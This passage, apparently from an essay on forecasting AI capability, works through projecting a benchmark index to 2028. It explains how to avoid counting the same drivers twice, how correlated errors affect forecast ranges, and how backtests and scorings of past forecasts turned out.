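Next, the forecaster lists every gain that might deserve an extra term, with its source, period and test settings:

| Possible extra gain | Evidence | Test settings | In the 14 points a year? | What to add |
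|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | o1's lead of 7.5 points over the best non-reasoning model, December 2024 | Reasoning training and longer answers together | Yes, all the record models since September 2024 can reason | Nothing |
| Longer thinking | Claude Sonnet 4.5's gain of 4.4 points, September 2025 | A budget of 32,000 tokens against none | Yes, and o1's lead also includes this kind of gain | Nothing |
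| Tools and agents | METR's agent tests, 2019–2026 | Command line and a scaffold | Partly, through benchmarks that use tools | Nothing |
| Computer use | OSWorld's rise from 12% to 72.6%, 2024–2025 | Screen, mouse and keyboard | Very little | Nothing |
| AI's help with research | METR's findings on models from all developers, November 2026 | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | Only the average help during the trend | Any increase |

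An extra term belongs in the forecast only if the driver is new, is changing pace, or affects the target without appearing in the trend. Computer use doesn't qualify here because the target is the ECI, which mostly leaves computer use out now and will still mostly leave it out in 2028. It would qualify in a forecast of office work. Similarly, someone forecasting software engineering should start from Epoch AI's separate software index.

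Figures used to measure past progress and project future progress also have to cover the same drivers and, ideally, the same period. Tadepalli models progress with a fixed amount of compute, so he can't use all the growth in METR's time horizon, because part of it came from increased compute. He multiplies the growth rate by software's estimated share, 46%, which lowers it from 1.93 to 0.89 natural-log units a year. This removes the overlap, but the 46% comes from a study of 2019 to 2025, while the growth rate covers only the period since 2023. Tadepalli acknowledges that some of his other growth rates also cover mismatched periods.

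### Three totals for September 2028

AI's help with research is the only gain in the list that may justify an extra term. METR's findings for all developers imply that this help now makes progress about 1.3 times as fast as in METR's comparison period, which covers the first half of the ECI trend. The speedup in that period is 1 by definition. If it then rose steadily to 1.3, the average speedup over the whole trend was about 1.1.

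For the high case, suppose that help rises from 1.3 to 2 over the next two years, an average of 1.65. The future pace is then 14 × 1.65/1.1, or 21 points a year, which adds 14 points over two years. The naive total instead multiplies the trend by 1.7, the estimate for Anthropic alone, and adds the full gains from reasoning and longer thinking:

| | Naive total | Corrected total | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
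| Best score in September 2026 | 166 | 166 | 166 |
| Two years at 14 points a year | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Reasoning models | 7.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Longer thinking | 4.4 | 0 | 0 |
| AI's help with research | 19.6 | 0 | 14 |
| **Best score in September 2028** | **225.5** | **194** | **208** |

The naive total is 31.5 points higher than the corrected one, equal to more than two years of progress at the trend's pace. The naive total counts longer thinking three times: in the trend, in o1's lead, and as a separate gain.

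The corrected total assumes that AI's help adds nothing beyond what the trend already shows. That may be too cautious, since even help that stayed at 1.3 would raise the forecast to about 199. But the public index shows little sign of faster growth so far. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra, the best score rose by about 14 points a year, the same as over the whole trend. The case for a forecast above 194 therefore depends on METR's evidence from inside Anthropic and on models that were not yet public.

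A forecast from inputs is a useful check. On the public scale, Ho, Denain and colleagues' average slope is about 9.2 points for each OOM of effective compute. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency sixfold, effective compute grows by 1.43 OOMs a year, which adds about 13 points a year and brings the score to 192. Multiplying by another factor of 3 for post-training would raise the result to 201, but it would count some gains twice because the sixfold estimate already includes some post-training. The result of 192 is close to the other forecast of 194, which is reassuring about the arithmetic but isn't independent confirmation, because both forecasts depend on the same kind of benchmark scores. A forecaster should use only one of them rather than add their gains together.

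### Errors that move together

Many forecasters estimate a range by drawing each uncertain number at random, independently of the others, thousands of times. This can make the range too wide or too narrow. For example, errors in the slope of capability against compute and in the rate of algorithmic progress largely cancel if both estimates come from the same data. Independent draws lose this cancellation, which makes the range too wide. Drawing the slope and the rate as pairs from the same fit preserves it.

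In forecasts, by contrast, the errors tend to reinforce each other, because slower compute growth would probably slow algorithmic progress too. Halving compute growth in the input forecast lowers the 2028 score from 192 to 186 if algorithmic progress is unaffected, and to 179 if algorithmic progress also halves, as it would in Whitfill and colleagues' model. If the contributions of compute and algorithms each have a standard deviation of 3 points, the total has a standard deviation of 4.2 points when they vary independently and 6 when they always move together.

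Tadepalli simulates whether AI research could keep accelerating without more compute or staff. In his model, this requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough relative to research inputs. Both conditions depend on the growth of research inputs, so each simulation links them by using the same growth value in both. The efficiency condition holds in 56% of simulations and the capability condition in 85%. Both hold in 49%, compared with about 48% if they were independent. The shared input makes little difference here, but a forecaster would have to include it to find that out.

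In his analysis, learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%. For a forecaster in this position, measuring efficiency better would therefore reduce uncertainty more than refining all the other inputs.

### Testing the method against the past

A forecaster can test a method by applying it only to data up to a past date and comparing the forecast with what happened. For the ECI, a straight line through the record-setting reasoning models from September 2024 to August 2025 rises by 14.0 points a year. Extended to June 2026, it predicts 162.0. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month. With a cut-off in April 2025, the line is steeper and predicts 164.5, 2 points too high. Adding o1's 7.5-point lead to the forecast from the August 2025 cut-off, as in the naive total, would have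 made it 7 points too high.

The same method fails badly with an earlier cut-off. A line through the record-setting models from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 rises by only 2.3 points a year and predicts 133 for June 2026, 29 points too low. Extrapolating from Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the faster pre-2024 rate of 8 points a year gives 146, still 16 points too low. Both forecasts count each gain only once, but they are too low because reasoning models had not yet appeared and other sources of progress were about to speed up.

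Even these tests slightly overstate the method's accuracy. Epoch AI re-estimated the old models' scores using later benchmarks, so a forecaster at the time would have seen somewhat different numbers. We also know only in hindsight that September 2024 is a good place to start the line. A stricter test would use the edition of the index available on the cut-off date and choose the starting point by a rule fixed in advance.

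Todd scored real forecasts in October 2026 and found the same kind of failure. Superforecasters, people with strong records in predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Three of Todd's own formal forecasts fell within his stated ranges, and the other two were much too low. For example, he expected AI to score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

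The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would first solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had given this only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making original discoveries. No adjustment for overlapping drivers would have corrected this miss, because the trend in test scores did not measure original discoveries.

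Todd counts AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts, with real progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, even though critics had said its model counted the same speed-up more than once. This shows that leaving out acceleration can cause a larger error than counting some of it twice. It doesn't show that the model's arithmetic was right, since one error can offset another.

Todd also blames a mistake about scale. He hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so early gains that looked tiny were signs of rapid improvement. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both this mistake and his choice of trend, and his forecasts became more accurate.
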